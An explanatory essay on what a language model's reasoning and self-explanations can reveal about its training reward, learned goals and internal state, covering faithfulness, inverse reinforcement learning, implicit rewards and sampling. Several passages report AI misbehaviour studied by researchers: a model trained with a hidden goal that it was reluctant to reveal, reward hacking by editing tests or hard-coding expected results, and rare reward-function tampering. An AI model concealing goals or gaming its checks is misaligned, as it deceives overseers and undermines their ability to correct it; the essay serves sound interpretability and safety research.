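# What a language model's own words can show about its reward function and internal state

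## Reward functions, internal states and generated text: the basic terms

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Current models can write out reasoning before they answer, explain an answer after giving it, and reply to questions about their aims or inner workings. Developers, safety researchers and users read this text for clues about which behaviour the model's training rewarded, what the model now tends to pursue, and what was happening inside it when it answered. Researchers do not yet know how far the text can support such conclusions.

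A language model's explanation of how it reached an answer can leave out computation that researchers find inside the network. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes an example in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025). Researchers at the company had Claude 3.5 Haiku add 36 and 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got there, it described the school method of carrying the 1. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) had traced part of the computation and found two paths running in parallel, one that estimated the rough size of the sum and another that determined the last digit. The model's explanation left out both paths. The tracing method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts, so it can't rule out that the model also carried the 1.

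The carried 1 is evidence only if the model would have been less likely to mention it had the network worked some other way. That seems doubtful here, because human writing about addition is full of carried 1s, and a model trained on it can produce the explanation however it did the sum. Researchers call an explanation plausible if it sounds reasonable to people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its decision (*LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, 2026).

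In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give four conditions for a model's stated reasoning to be faithful. First, each step must affect the answer, so replacing a step with its negation should change the answer. Second, the conclusion must come from the steps. In their example, a prompt about a right triangle with sides of 5, 12 and 13 cm includes a false hint that the sides add up to 32. A model might copy the 32 into its last line without mentioning the hint, in which case the derivation above it had little to do with the answer. Third, the account must disclose every critical cause, though not every internal operation. The paper is less clear about the fourth condition, that the reasoning be sound. It calls all four conditions jointly necessary, yet it grants that a model can reason badly, and a faithful account of bad reasoning would have to include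 the mistakes.

### Tokens, activations and policies

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To produce the next token, it turns each token so far into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers that multiply and recombine them. The layers multiply by billions of numbers called weights, which are set during training and normally stay fixed while people use the model. The intermediate results are called activations, and the model computes them anew for each text. The last layer produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary. A program picks one token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

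A model's internal state is its pattern of activations while it processes a text. Researchers can test whether a pattern affects the output by changing it. When Anthropic researchers asked a model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, they found activations representing Texas as an intermediate step to the answer, Austin. When they replaced the Texas pattern with the one for California, the model answered Sacramento. So a statement about a model's internal state can be right or wrong, at least where researchers know which pattern to look for.

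The term policy comes from reinforcement learning. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) defines it as a mapping from the history to a probability distribution over the next action. In a language model, the history is the text so far and the action is the next token. Multiplying the token probabilities gives the probability of a whole response y to a prompt x, written p(y | x). The policy therefore assigns a probability to every response the model could give to every prompt, and any single response is one draw from it.

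### How training changes the weights

Pretraining starts from random weights. The training program runs the network over an enormous body of text, compares the predicted probabilities with the token that came next, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more likely. Most of what a model can do, including its ability to sound like a person explaining something, first develops during pretraining.

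Fine-tuning on demonstrations repeats the procedure with a smaller, chosen set of prompts and good responses. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, write its objective next to that of reinforcement learning (RL), which makes the difference easy to see. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights to

maximise Σ log p(y | x), summed over the prompts and responses (x, y) in the dataset.

RL needs no supplied responses. The model generates its own response ŷ, an outside function R scores it, and the objective becomes

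maximise Σ E[ R(x, ŷ) ], summed over the prompts x, with ŷ drawn from p(· | x),

where E stands for the average over draws. Suppose a model writes eight programs for one task and three of them pass the tests. The common methods make the tokens in those three likelier and the tokens in the other five less likely. If the model wrote reasoning before the code, the update usually covers the reasoning as well, so a muddled argument that happened to precede a passing program gets a push along with the program.

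Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish reward functions R by source: engineers write some by hand, some are learned from people's demonstrations, goals or preferences, and others use rewards that another AI model generates. Whatever the source, the score normally goes only to the procedure that updates the weights, so the model doesn't receive it as input. The weights contain the changes that the scores caused, but not a readable copy of R.

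Textbook language obscures this. In the standard framing that Leike and colleagues use, the user supplies a reward alongside each observation, and the agent's objective is to collect as much reward as possible. The essay *Models Don’t “Get Reward”* objects to the usual picture of a dog that learns to sit because it likes biscuits. It says RL is closer to asking a hundred dogs to sit and breeding from the ones that do, which eventually produces a dog that sits on command without any dog ever having had a biscuit. The analogy is imperfect, since RL usually adjusts one network little by little rather than choosing among a hundred. Alex Turner made the underlying point earlier, in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), where he described reward as chiseling patterns of computation into a network.

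The mechanism shows only that training on a reward doesn't by itself make that reward the model's goal. The essay on dogs goes too far in arguing that, because a trained model is never shown any reward, its goal obviously won't be to get more. Language models have already been trained on a lot of text about rewards, tests and graders before RL starts, and RL could strengthen behaviour that draws on those concepts. A prompt can also describe the scoring rule, and a few designs feed reward values to the network.

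### Four meanings of "its reward function"

People who ask about a model's reward function may have any of four things in mind.

The training reward is the score that the training process actually gave to outputs. It lives in the developer's code and logs.

A learned reward model is a separate network that scores responses. As *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) describes, developers typically start from an existing language model and train it on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected, to score the chosen one higher. The reward model's score may be the entire training reward or only part of it.

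The reward that would rationalise the policy is a scoring rule, constructed by an analyst, under which the observed behaviour would be the best available. Yu and colleagues note that the search for such a rule has no unique solution, because several distinct rewards may explain the same behaviour. Any language model also defines an implicit reward through the log probabilities it assigns to responses. In that sense, even a model that never went through RL has a reward function, so having one doesn't show how the model was trained.

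The learned goal is whatever the trained model in fact tends to pursue, including in situations that its training never covered.

An invented example shows how these terms differ. A company builds an assistant that suggests dinners. It pays people to compare pairs of suggestions and trains a reward model on their choices. Because the raters were in a hurry, the reward model gives higher scores to suggestions with short ingredient lists. During RL, the training reward is the reward model's score minus a penalty for any recipe over 500 words. The finished assistant recommends pasta almost every evening. An observer could rationalise this with a rule that gives a point for pasta, or equally well with one that gives a point for any dish ready in twenty minutes. The assistant's actual tendency might instead be to repeat whatever the user praised last time, which would go unnoticed until a user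 praised a different dish.

*Models Don't "Get Reward"* describes a real case with the same structure. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play the video game CoinRun, rewarding it for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to reach the coin, but when the coin was moved to the left in testing, the agent still ran right. It had been rewarded for reaching the coin but had learned a tendency to go right, which produced the same behaviour during training.

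Leike and colleagues hoped that learning the reward separately from the policy would make systems easier to check. They wrote that if we understand the reward function, we know what the agent is optimizing for. CoinRun is a counterexample if "optimizing for" refers to the learned goal, because everyone understood the reward but couldn't use it to predict where the agent would run. The same paper does make the needed distinction between the alignment of the reward model and the alignment of the policy.

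### Three kinds of text

What a model writes about itself also comes in different kinds, and each stands in a different relation to the behaviour it describes.

The reasoning a model writes before an answer or action, called the chain of thought, can help to cause what follows, because every token the model writes becomes input for the next one. The dinner assistant might write that the user sounds tired and then suggest something quick. But the reasoning may not influence the answer just because it comes first. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, trained simple classifiers, known as probes, on a model's activations at the last token before the reasoning began. On most tasks the probes predicted the final answer with a score above 0.9, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Pushing the activations along the direction a probe had found often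 flipped the answer, so the early signal helped determine the answer, and in those cases the model had largely settled on one before it wrote its reasoning.

An explanation given after the behaviour can only report on it and cannot have caused it. The model's account of carrying the 1 is an explanation of this sort. When the model explains itself within the same conversation, the network can still draw on activations from earlier tokens, so the report could be accurate. But the model could more easily read the transcript and guess, as any outsider could. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) notes that explanations can be unfaithful both in the chain of thought and after the fact.

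When someone asks the dinner assistant directly what it is trying to achieve, or whether it is uncertain, its answer may not be tied to any particular behaviour. Pres and colleagues separate such self-descriptions into claims about behaviour ("I would refuse this request but not that one") and claims about internal mechanisms. Claims about behaviour are comparatively easy to check, for example by making both requests. Checking a claim about a mechanism requires access to the activations, and checking a claim about a goal requires tests across many situations, preferably unfamiliar ones. Models can also evade direct questions. Anthropic trained a variant of Claude to pursue a hidden goal, appeasing the biases of reward models. The model was reluctant to reveal this goal when researchers asked, but their tools found features inside the network for appeasing those biases.

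### Confabulation in people

The suspicion that fluent reasons may have little to do with causes is older than language models. Psychologists call it confabulation when a person sincerely gives a made-up explanation. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe asking 52 passers-by, under the guise of a consumer survey, which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. When asked for their reasons, nobody mentioned position, and when the interviewers asked about it directly, almost everyone denied that it had affected their choice.

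Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people in this situation report what they judge would plausibly lead someone to such a choice, rather than consulting a memory of how they decided. These reports are therefore correct when the true cause happens to be plausible, but a stocking's position on a table isn't a plausible reason to choose it. Anthropic guesses something similar about the sum. The model may have learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people wrote, but learned to do arithmetic directly, without explanations to imitate.

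The stocking study shows less than its reputation suggests. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that some shoppers may have denied the position effect to avoid looking foolish, and that their studies don't show that people could never report accurately. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics have confused the causes of a decision process with the process itself, which is the proper object of introspection. The argument has some merit, because no shopper could have observed the position effect from inside a single choice. It appears only in the tally of many people's choices. Much of what one would like to ask a language model about is also impossible to observe from inside a single response, but researchers have options that the interviewers in the shop lacked. They can run the same model again, change one thing in the prompt, and look at the activations.

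### From reward to inference

Several steps separate a model's training reward from what a reader concludes from its words. Training uses the reward to produce a policy, and different rewards can produce the same policy. Sampling then draws one text from the many the policy allows. Finally, the reader forms a belief about the model from that text, usually by assuming that the stated reasons are the ones that drove the model's behavior. Inferring the learned goal or internal state does not require working back through training, because both belong to the trained model, but it still involves the sampling and the reader's assumption. A developer who wants to know the training reward can often read the code that computes it instead.

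## Why behaviour does not fix a unique reward function

Outsiders usually can't read the code that computed a model's training reward, but they can watch what the model does and try to infer the reward from that. Researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Ordinary RL produces a policy from a reward function, while IRL looks for a reward function that would explain a given policy. AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) defines the task more strictly as inferring a reward function R from a policy that an agent computed from R. This definition assumes that the policy did come from a reward, in a way the observer understands.

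In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) worked out the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. Even when the observer knows the whole policy and knows that it is optimal, this set is large, a problem they called degeneracy. To choose one, they proposed heuristics that favour reward functions under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by as much as possible. These heuristics give a definite answer, but the behaviour is no evidence that the true reward function favours the observed policy by a wide margin.

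### Rewards that leave behaviour unchanged

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that a constant reward function, which gives everything the same score, makes every action optimal and so fits any behaviour. An observer would reasonably discard it as a useless explanation, even though it fits the behaviour.

Rescaling is less troubling, because doubling every score or adding ten to each leaves the best action unchanged. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, regard this ambiguity as harmless because the order of preference stays the same. However, the added constant must be the same for every alternative. Adding ten points per token instead of per response would favour long responses.

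A third family of equivalent rewards adds points along the way that come to the same total on every route to the goal. Suppose a delivery robot gets 10 points for reaching a door three steps down a corridor. A second reward function gives the same 10 points, plus one point for each step towards the door and minus one for each step back. If there is no discount for delay, every route to the door earns exactly three extra points, because each step back cancels a step forward. The two functions therefore rank those routes identically. Someone reading them would conclude that the first rewards only arrival and the second rewards progress, yet the fully trained robot could take the same route under either.

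The general version is called potential-based shaping. Pick any function Υ that assigns a number to each state, and let γ be the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 by which the agent shrinks rewards for each step of delay. Then replace the reward F for moving from state s to state s′ with

F + γΥ(s′) − Υ(s).

Along a path, the added terms cancel in pairs and leave only the potential of the starting state, which the agent can't change. Cao and colleagues credit a 1999 paper by Ng and co-authors with showing that adding these terms preserves the optimal policies in every environment.

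Other candidate reward functions fit the same observations but would lead to different behaviour in new situations. The dinner assistant's nightly pasta, for instance, fits both a rule about pasta and a rule about quick dishes. Observing what the assistant chooses for a user who owns only slow-cooking pasta could help distinguish the two. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a result by Amin and Singh that this kind of ambiguity disappears, apart from scale and a constant, if the observer can see optimal behaviour across a wide enough class of environments. The behaviour has to be optimal because an assistant that makes a poor choice for the new user would mislead the observer about the rule.

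### Recovering a reward from a language model's probabilities

Language models offer an unusually favourable case, because an analyst with access to the weights can compute the probability of any response. In training on human preferences, developers commonly maximise a reward while penalising the model for drifting away from the version they started with, called the reference model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the objective as

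maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x) ).

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the trained policy gives to response y after prompt x, and π_ref(y|x) is the probability that the reference model gives to it. The KL divergence is the sum over responses of π(y|x) · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ), which is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they become more different. β sets the strength of the KL penalty, which keeps the model near the kinds of text on which the reward model is accurate and makes it less likely to collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

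The best possible policy under this objective has a simple form:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x).

Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) over all responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why the policy on the left, π*, is the optimum, we can use the formula to write r in terms of π*. The objective for a prompt then becomes β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π*.

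Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β · log Z(x).

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C, with rewards 0, 1 and 2, and let β = 1.

| Response | π_ref | r | π_ref · exp(r) | π | log(π/π_ref) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.18 | −1.03 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.815 | 0.29 | −0.03 |
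| C | 0.2 | 2 | 1.478 | 0.53 | 0.97 |

The fourth column adds up to Z = 2.793. The trained policy still gives A nearly a fifth of the probability, although A's reward is 0. If the policy always produced C, its reward would be 2 and its penalty would be log 5, or about 1.61, for a net score of 0.39. The unchanged reference model would score 0.70, and the policy in the table scores 1.03.

An analyst who has π and π_ref but does not know r can compute the values in the last column. The differences between these values match those between the original rewards, with B 1 higher than A and C 1 higher than B. Adding log Z, which is 1.03, to each value would restore the original rewards of 0, 1 and 2, but computing Z requires knowing those rewards. Rewards of 5, 6 and 7 would have produced the same policy.

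Rafailov and colleagues prove the general result that two rewards that differ only by a function of the prompt lead to the same optimal policy. Because that function can take a different value for each prompt, the analyst can't compare scores across prompts either. The analyst could tell from the dinner assistant's probabilities that its reward function scored soup above stew for a user with a cold, but not whether it gave ten extra points to everything the assistant wrote to users with colds.

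Behaviour also doesn't reveal the scale of the rewards unless the analyst knows β. Doubling the rewards to (0, 2, 4) and β to 2 leaves every exponent r/β, and therefore the policy, unchanged. A model with a strong preference and a heavy penalty can therefore behave exactly like one with a weak preference and a light penalty.

The recovery has other requirements, and small departures from them give wrong answers that look normal. An analyst who didn't have the reference model and assumed that it gave all three responses equal probability would infer gaps of 0.49 and 0.59, when both are 1. If the developers had stopped training early, at probabilities of about (0.33, 0.32, 0.35), an analyst who assumed that training had reached the optimum would infer gaps of about 0.5. Even a model that never went through RL has an implicit reward, so getting an answer doesn't confirm that the assumptions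 held. A person reading one response doesn't have the probabilities needed for the calculation.

### What a second setting adds

In the example above, the response ends the episode. In a game or a long coding task, an action also affects which situations come next. An agent may therefore choose an action for its immediate reward or for the later rewards it makes possible, and an observer can't tell which from the choice alone.

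Cao and colleagues make this precise for agents that maximise reward plus a bonus for keeping their choices random, with a weight λ on the bonus. The bonus acts much like the KL penalty with a reference model that gives every action the same probability. They show that the rewards consistent with a policy are exactly those of the form

f(s, a) = λ · log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ · Σ T(s′|s, a) · v(s′), summed over next states s′,

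where T gives the probability of moving to s′ after action a in state s. The function v is the value of being in each state, and it can be anything at all. With γ = 0 the future drops out, and v(s) has the same role as the unknown constant for each prompt. Counting unknowns gives the same result. With 3 states and 4 actions, a reward function has 12 numbers. The policy supplies only 9 independent ones, because its probabilities in each state must add up to one, and the remaining 3 are the values of v.

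They also show how to remove most of the ambiguity. Suppose an observer sees two agents that have the same reward function but different discount factors, or that act in environments with different transition probabilities. If the discount factors or transition probabilities differ enough, at most one reward function, up to a constant, fits both agents. For example, suppose one agent regularly walks through a particular room, and a second agent has the same rewards but barely cares about the future. If the second agent also goes there, being in the room is probably rewarded. If it stays away, the first agent was probably passing through to reach a later reward.

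The observer must know both policies, the transition probabilities, the discount factors and λ, and each agent must be optimal in its own setting. Cao and colleagues add that the equations may be unstable, so small errors in the estimated policies could cause large errors in the inferred reward.

Trying a language model on unfamiliar prompts generally doesn't supply the second setting. The theorem requires an agent that has found the best policy for the new setting, whereas a deployed model applies the policy it already has, so new prompts reveal more of that policy. A test based on the theorem would require training another model on the same reward under a different discount factor, and a developer who could do that already has the reward.

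Even when the evidence leaves several candidate reward functions, they may not differ on anything the observer needs to know. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call the rewards that fit the available evidence the feasible set, which new evidence can only shrink. They recommend the choice with the smallest worst-case loss across this set, and they use the size of that loss to measure how uninformative the evidence is for the purpose. In the three-response example, C scores 2 higher than A under every candidate if β is known, but the policy doesn't show whether C's score is positive.

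### Agents that reason badly

Every inference so far has relied on an account of how the agent turns its reward into behaviour, which IRL researchers call a behavioural model. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) analyse the three standard ones. In the first, the agent always acts optimally. In the second, it trades reward against randomness, as in Cao and colleagues' setting. In the third, Boltzmann rationality, it makes mistakes at random, but makes a mistake less often the more reward it would lose. Skalse and Abate expect all such models to be wrong about people to some extent. For instance, most IRL methods assume that people discount the future at a steady rate, while psychologists find that people put disproportionate weight on the immediate present.

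It then matters how much a slightly wrong behavioural model can distort the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate derive exact conditions for the errors each standard model can tolerate. They cite earlier experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong behavioural models caused large errors in the inferred reward and better models reduced them. They also note that these errors matter more for some uses than for others. An engineer who wants a robot to copy a demonstration can accept a false reward that produces the right movements, but someone who wants to know what the demonstrator was trying to achieve needs an accurate one.

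Armstrong and Mindermann consider an observer who doesn't know how rational an agent is and has to infer its reasoning along with its reward. They split the agent into a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward into a policy and includes the agent's biases and errors. The observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R) = π. For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward. The proof uses the planner that ignores its input and always produces π.

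The dinner assistant would suggest pasta every night if it were a competent planner that gets a point for pasta, a perverse planner that loses a point for pasta and always picks the worst option, or a planner with no preferences that suggests pasta by habit. Its behaviour fits all three explanations equally well. Watching it for longer doesn't help, because we can adjust each explanation to fit whatever it does next.

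Preferring simpler explanations does not rule out the perverse planner. Armstrong and Mindermann measured an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Silly explanations like the perverse planner were among the simplest, because a few extra lines of code turn a description of the policy into any of them. A sensible explanation, such as an assistant that values variety but forgets what it suggested yesterday, needs a longer description. An observer can also take any sensible explanation and reverse the sign of both the reward and the planner, which gives an explanation of about the same length with the opposite goal. These results are partly informal, because program length depends on the programming language, and one could design a language to make the sensible explanation shortest. But I know of no natural reason to expect such a language, and the paper's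 conclusion doesn't depend on an exotic one.

They propose adding assumptions that can't be inferred from behaviour, such as which actions count as mistakes. People make such assumptions about one another all the time and often reach the same conclusions, so they presumably share many of these assumptions. A language model's developers know how the training procedure used scores to update the model, which gives them independent grounds for connecting the training reward to the policy. Nobody has comparable knowledge of how a learned goal inside the network, if there is one, produces behaviour. An observer who assumes that the model competently pursues its goals has borrowed that assumption from human psychology.

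### From a known reward to an unknown goal

Inferring behaviour from a reward function fails too. The CoinRun agent kept running to the right after its developers moved the coin. A rule that rewarded touching the coin and a rule that rewarded reaching the right-hand end would have given a successful run the same score in every training level. The updates would also have been the same, so the scores could not have favoured one goal over the other. Something else must have determined which one the agent learned, perhaps how easily the network could learn each behaviour.

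Moving the coin separated the two rules, but it did not show whether the agent was aiming for the end of the level or had only learned to move right. This is Armstrong and Mindermann's problem again. A further test would be to place a wall halfway along the level, with a detour to the left. An agent aiming for the end should take the detour, if it is capable enough to find it.

Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* gives a reason to expect such gaps between reward and goal. Suppose engineers train a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. At those moments the network is mostly processing rubbish and bins, so the updates strengthen those computations. The robot would become intent on the button only if it first produced plans about the button and training reinforced them. Turner also argues that selecting for agents that get a lot of reward need not produce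 agents that want reward. If an agent scores only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects as strongly for seeking red objects as for seeking reward. He restricts his argument to methods that adjust a policy directly from its scores, and he allows that some agents might come to value reward.

One reply is that reward and task rarely match as perfectly as in the example of the red object, because graders have flaws. Wherever a flaw lets a bad answer score well, a policy that chooses whatever it expects to score well will beat one that sincerely attempts the task, and training should gradually favour it. This is a good objection to the claim that selection is neutral, but it doesn't establish that training produces a policy that cares about reward in general. A policy that had learned a separate trick for each flaw could score just as well.

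People also disagree about which algorithms the argument covers. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on a discussion forum, reports the writer gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of RL algorithms. Part of this disagreement may come from using "target" in two senses. *Two notions of a goal* separates what the training process optimises from what the agent's actions aim at. When training stops before deployment, only the second continues, but both continue in an agent that keeps learning as it acts, which makes them harder to tell apart.

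Turner has since given up part of his case. He had argued that an agent early in training wouldn't know about reward and so couldn't have reward-focused thoughts for the updates to strengthen. Pretraining undermines that argument for language models. In *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, he considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, but still doesn't expect ordinary RL to produce it spontaneously. He distinguishes it from finding unintended solutions, which models often do, for example by writing the expected test results directly into a program. As evidence that models don't pursue the reward signal itself, he cites an Anthropic experiment in which Claude had opportunities to modify its own reward function and, by his count, did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. He acknowledges that the experiment tests only tampering, and that a model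 could act for the sake of reward without modifying its reward function.

Some people who replied to the essay doubted that the distinction matters much. One described o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, as wanting to "solve the task" in a sense closer to the reward than to people's intentions, since interfering with the test code could count as solving it. Another pointed out that a deployed model usually has no reward signal to overwrite, so the two kinds of agent might behave alike. But the distinction would matter for safety work, because a developer who was sure that a model pursued its reward would know its goal and could concentrate on making the reward hard to exploit. The tendency to pursue reward may also grow during training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and Nitishinskaya, 2026) found that, as RL training went on, a model sided more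 often with what it believed the grader rewarded.

### Statements about the reward

When a user asks a model what its training rewarded, the reply comes from the same policy as its other outputs and may reveal little about the reward. Suppose one company trains a model with a reward for accurate answers to science questions, and another trains the same starting model with a reward for short ones. Neither company scores replies to the question "What were you rewarded for?" The reward is therefore constant for that prompt, and the formula for the optimal policy gives back the reference model, which here is the starting model. Both trained models would answer "accuracy" exactly as often as the starting model did, so a reader could not use the answer to tell which company trained the model.

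Suppose instead that raters at both companies like to hear "accuracy" and give that reply one point more than any other. With β = 1, a reply with a probability of 0.6 in the starting model rises to 0.80 in both trained models. Reward now helps cause the statement, but the raters were rewarding the statement itself. The reader still can't tell which model was rewarded for accurate answers and which for short ones.

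In real training, all prompts share the same weights, so rewarding short science answers may also change what a model says about itself. Its statements would then be some evidence about the reward. A model may also repeat a description of the reward that its developers included in its training data or prompt. Such a statement is about as reliable as the description and the model's recall of it. In either case, the strength of the evidence depends on how much more likely the statement is under one reward than under another.

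When a model mentions reward in its reasoning, the same difficulty arises in identifying its learned goal. In the follow-up essay, Turner considers a model that writes that it should do something to get a higher reward. The model might be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or imitating what people have written about AI systems. It might also want reward as a means to some other end, or for its own sake. Distinguishing these possibilities would require a situation in which they lead to different actions, like the one created for the CoinRun agent by moving the coin.

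## How random sampling limits what one transcript shows

A transcript records a single run of a model, including any reasoning and actions. Because the model samples its tokens randomly, it may write about getting a higher reward in one run and not mention it in the next, even with the same prompt and weights.

### From scores to a chosen token

At each step, the network scores every possible next token, and a rule outside the network then selects one. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) distinguishes the scores from this rule.

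The scores can be any numbers, so a function called softmax converts them into probabilities. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. A setting called temperature, T, divides the scores beforehand. The probability of token i, with score zᵢ, is

p(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σ exp(zⱼ / T), summed over all tokens j.

Suppose the dinner assistant is about to name a dish and only three tokens have any real chance: "pasta" with a score of 2, "soup" with 1 and "curry" with 0.

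| Setting | pasta | soup | curry |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| T = 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| T = 1, top-p = 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0 |

Lowering the temperature shifts probability towards the most likely token. The last row adds top-p truncation, which keeps tokens in order of probability, from the highest down, until their total reaches p, then discards the rest and rescales the probabilities of those it kept. "Pasta" and "soup" together reach 0.91, so "curry" can't appear. These settings act outside the network, so a model asked to guess its own temperature would have to infer it from the text it had written.

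The network produced the same scores in all three rows. Someone who read a thousand responses generated with the last setting would never see curry, and might wrongly conclude that the network gave it no chance. Shkolnikov measured this effect in two models with public weights, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. He gave each model a record, such as an equipment log with seven warnings, and asked a yes-or-no question about it. After truncation, the false answer could still be sampled in only 123 of 480 cases for Gemma and 31 of 480 for Qwen. In those cases, about one in five sampled answers was false, including some where the model had scored the true answer higher.

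A false answer that ranked second among the model's possible answers is poor evidence that the model favours deceiving people, though it still misleads the user who receives it.

### How one draw changes the rest of a run

The longer a sampled text is, the greater the chance that it contains some less likely tokens. If the most likely token had a probability of 0.9 at each of 20 steps, sampling would choose it every time in only about 12% of runs. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes the possible continuations as a branching tree, with sampling following one path through it.

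Sampling a different token often changes only the wording, but sometimes it changes the conclusion. An assistant suggesting a meal might sample "soup" and then explain that soup is light and suits a cold evening, or sample "pasta" and explain that it takes only ten minutes to make. Either explanation reads as though the reason came before the choice, but the model may have written it to fit a randomly sampled token.

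Shkolnikov tested this by having each model sample one of ten numbered options and leaving the result in the conversation. The model's later preferences matched the sampled option in about 99% of branches, and its explanations were also consistent with that option. In a control condition, the prompt supplied both a choice and a reason, and the models repeated that reason. The models could therefore report a reason that was in the text, but they also gave reasons for options they had picked by random sampling.

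Consistency within a transcript is weaker evidence than it looks. Ten sentences that fit the same aim are not ten independent observations, because one early random draw may have influenced the rest. Researchers can test whether a particular sentence had this effect by restarting the run from that point.

### Runs at temperature 0

Token scores can't be divided by a temperature of 0, so at that setting programs take the highest-scoring token every time. This should make runs identical, but it often doesn't. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) investigates why.

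Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change a result. A forum summary of *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an example: adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because rounding loses the 0.1, while subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first leaves 0.1. The paper traces most of this variation to server load. A provider processes requests from many users together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the computer carries out the arithmetic. Many engineers had assumed that the order varied because parallel processors finish at unpredictable moments. Willison (2025), in *11th September 2025*, quotes the paper's point that batch size has this effect on other kinds of chip as well as on graphics processors.

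When two tokens have almost the same score, a tiny change in the scores can switch which one is chosen and change the text that follows. Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), a software vendor's page about the lab's work, reports 80 distinct outputs from 1,000 identical runs. All the outputs matched once the arithmetic no longer depended on the batch.

Repeated runs at temperature 0 are identical, so a thousand carry no more information than one. They don't show how close the alternatives were, since scores of 2 and 1.99 lead to the same token as scores of 2 and −5. The response may not even be the most probable one. Suppose that under ordinary sampling the assistant begins with "pasta" 60% of the time and then names one of six equally likely sauces, and otherwise says "soup again". Temperature 0 produces pasta with one particular sauce, which has a probability of 0.1,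 although "soup again" has a probability of 0.4.

### Choices a model says it made silently

Sampling also affects what a model says about its own past. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions, in which a user asks a chat model to think of an object without naming it and then tries to identify it with yes-or-no questions. They argue that the model generates answers that fit its earlier ones without settling on an object at the start, and that it names an object only when the user gives up and asks. If the user regenerates that last reply, the model sometimes names a different object that fits all the answers just as well. *Demystifying the oracle* (2026), which describes a classroom version of the game, compares this with physicist John Wheeler's "surprise version", in which the object emerges from the questions.

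In *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) told 17 models, most from 2024 and early 2025, to think of a whole number from 1 to 10. They then asked whether it was a particular number. They asked about only one number in each run, and did 200 runs for each number. If a model had chosen a number before the question arrived and answered honestly, its rates of saying yes would add up to 1 across the ten numbers. Seven of the models never said yes to any number, so their rates added up to 0.

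Three models had sums close to 1, at least one of them probably by coincidence. A version of GPT-4o had a sum of 1.085 with ten numbers, but 2.18 when the range was 1 to 3 and 0.08 when it was 1 to 20. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.1 raised its rate of saying yes to 7 from about 61% to 90%, and cut its rate for 8 from 12.5% to 0.5%. That doesn't show the model was more decided, because the setting only changed how the program drew tokens from the scores. Even a sum of exactly 1 wouldn't prove that the model had made a choice in that run, since a model that always said yes to 7 and no to everything else would also score 1.

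Huang and colleagues also had GPT-4o think of an object and answer up to 250 questions comparing it with other objects. It contradicted itself in 86.5% of trials. When they told the model at every step which object it had in mind, it still contradicted itself in 79% of trials, and in 72.5% when they also supplied the correct rankings of the objects. This suggests that the contradictions came mainly from trouble with the comparisons, whereas Huang and colleagues attribute them mainly to the model not having secretly chosen an object.

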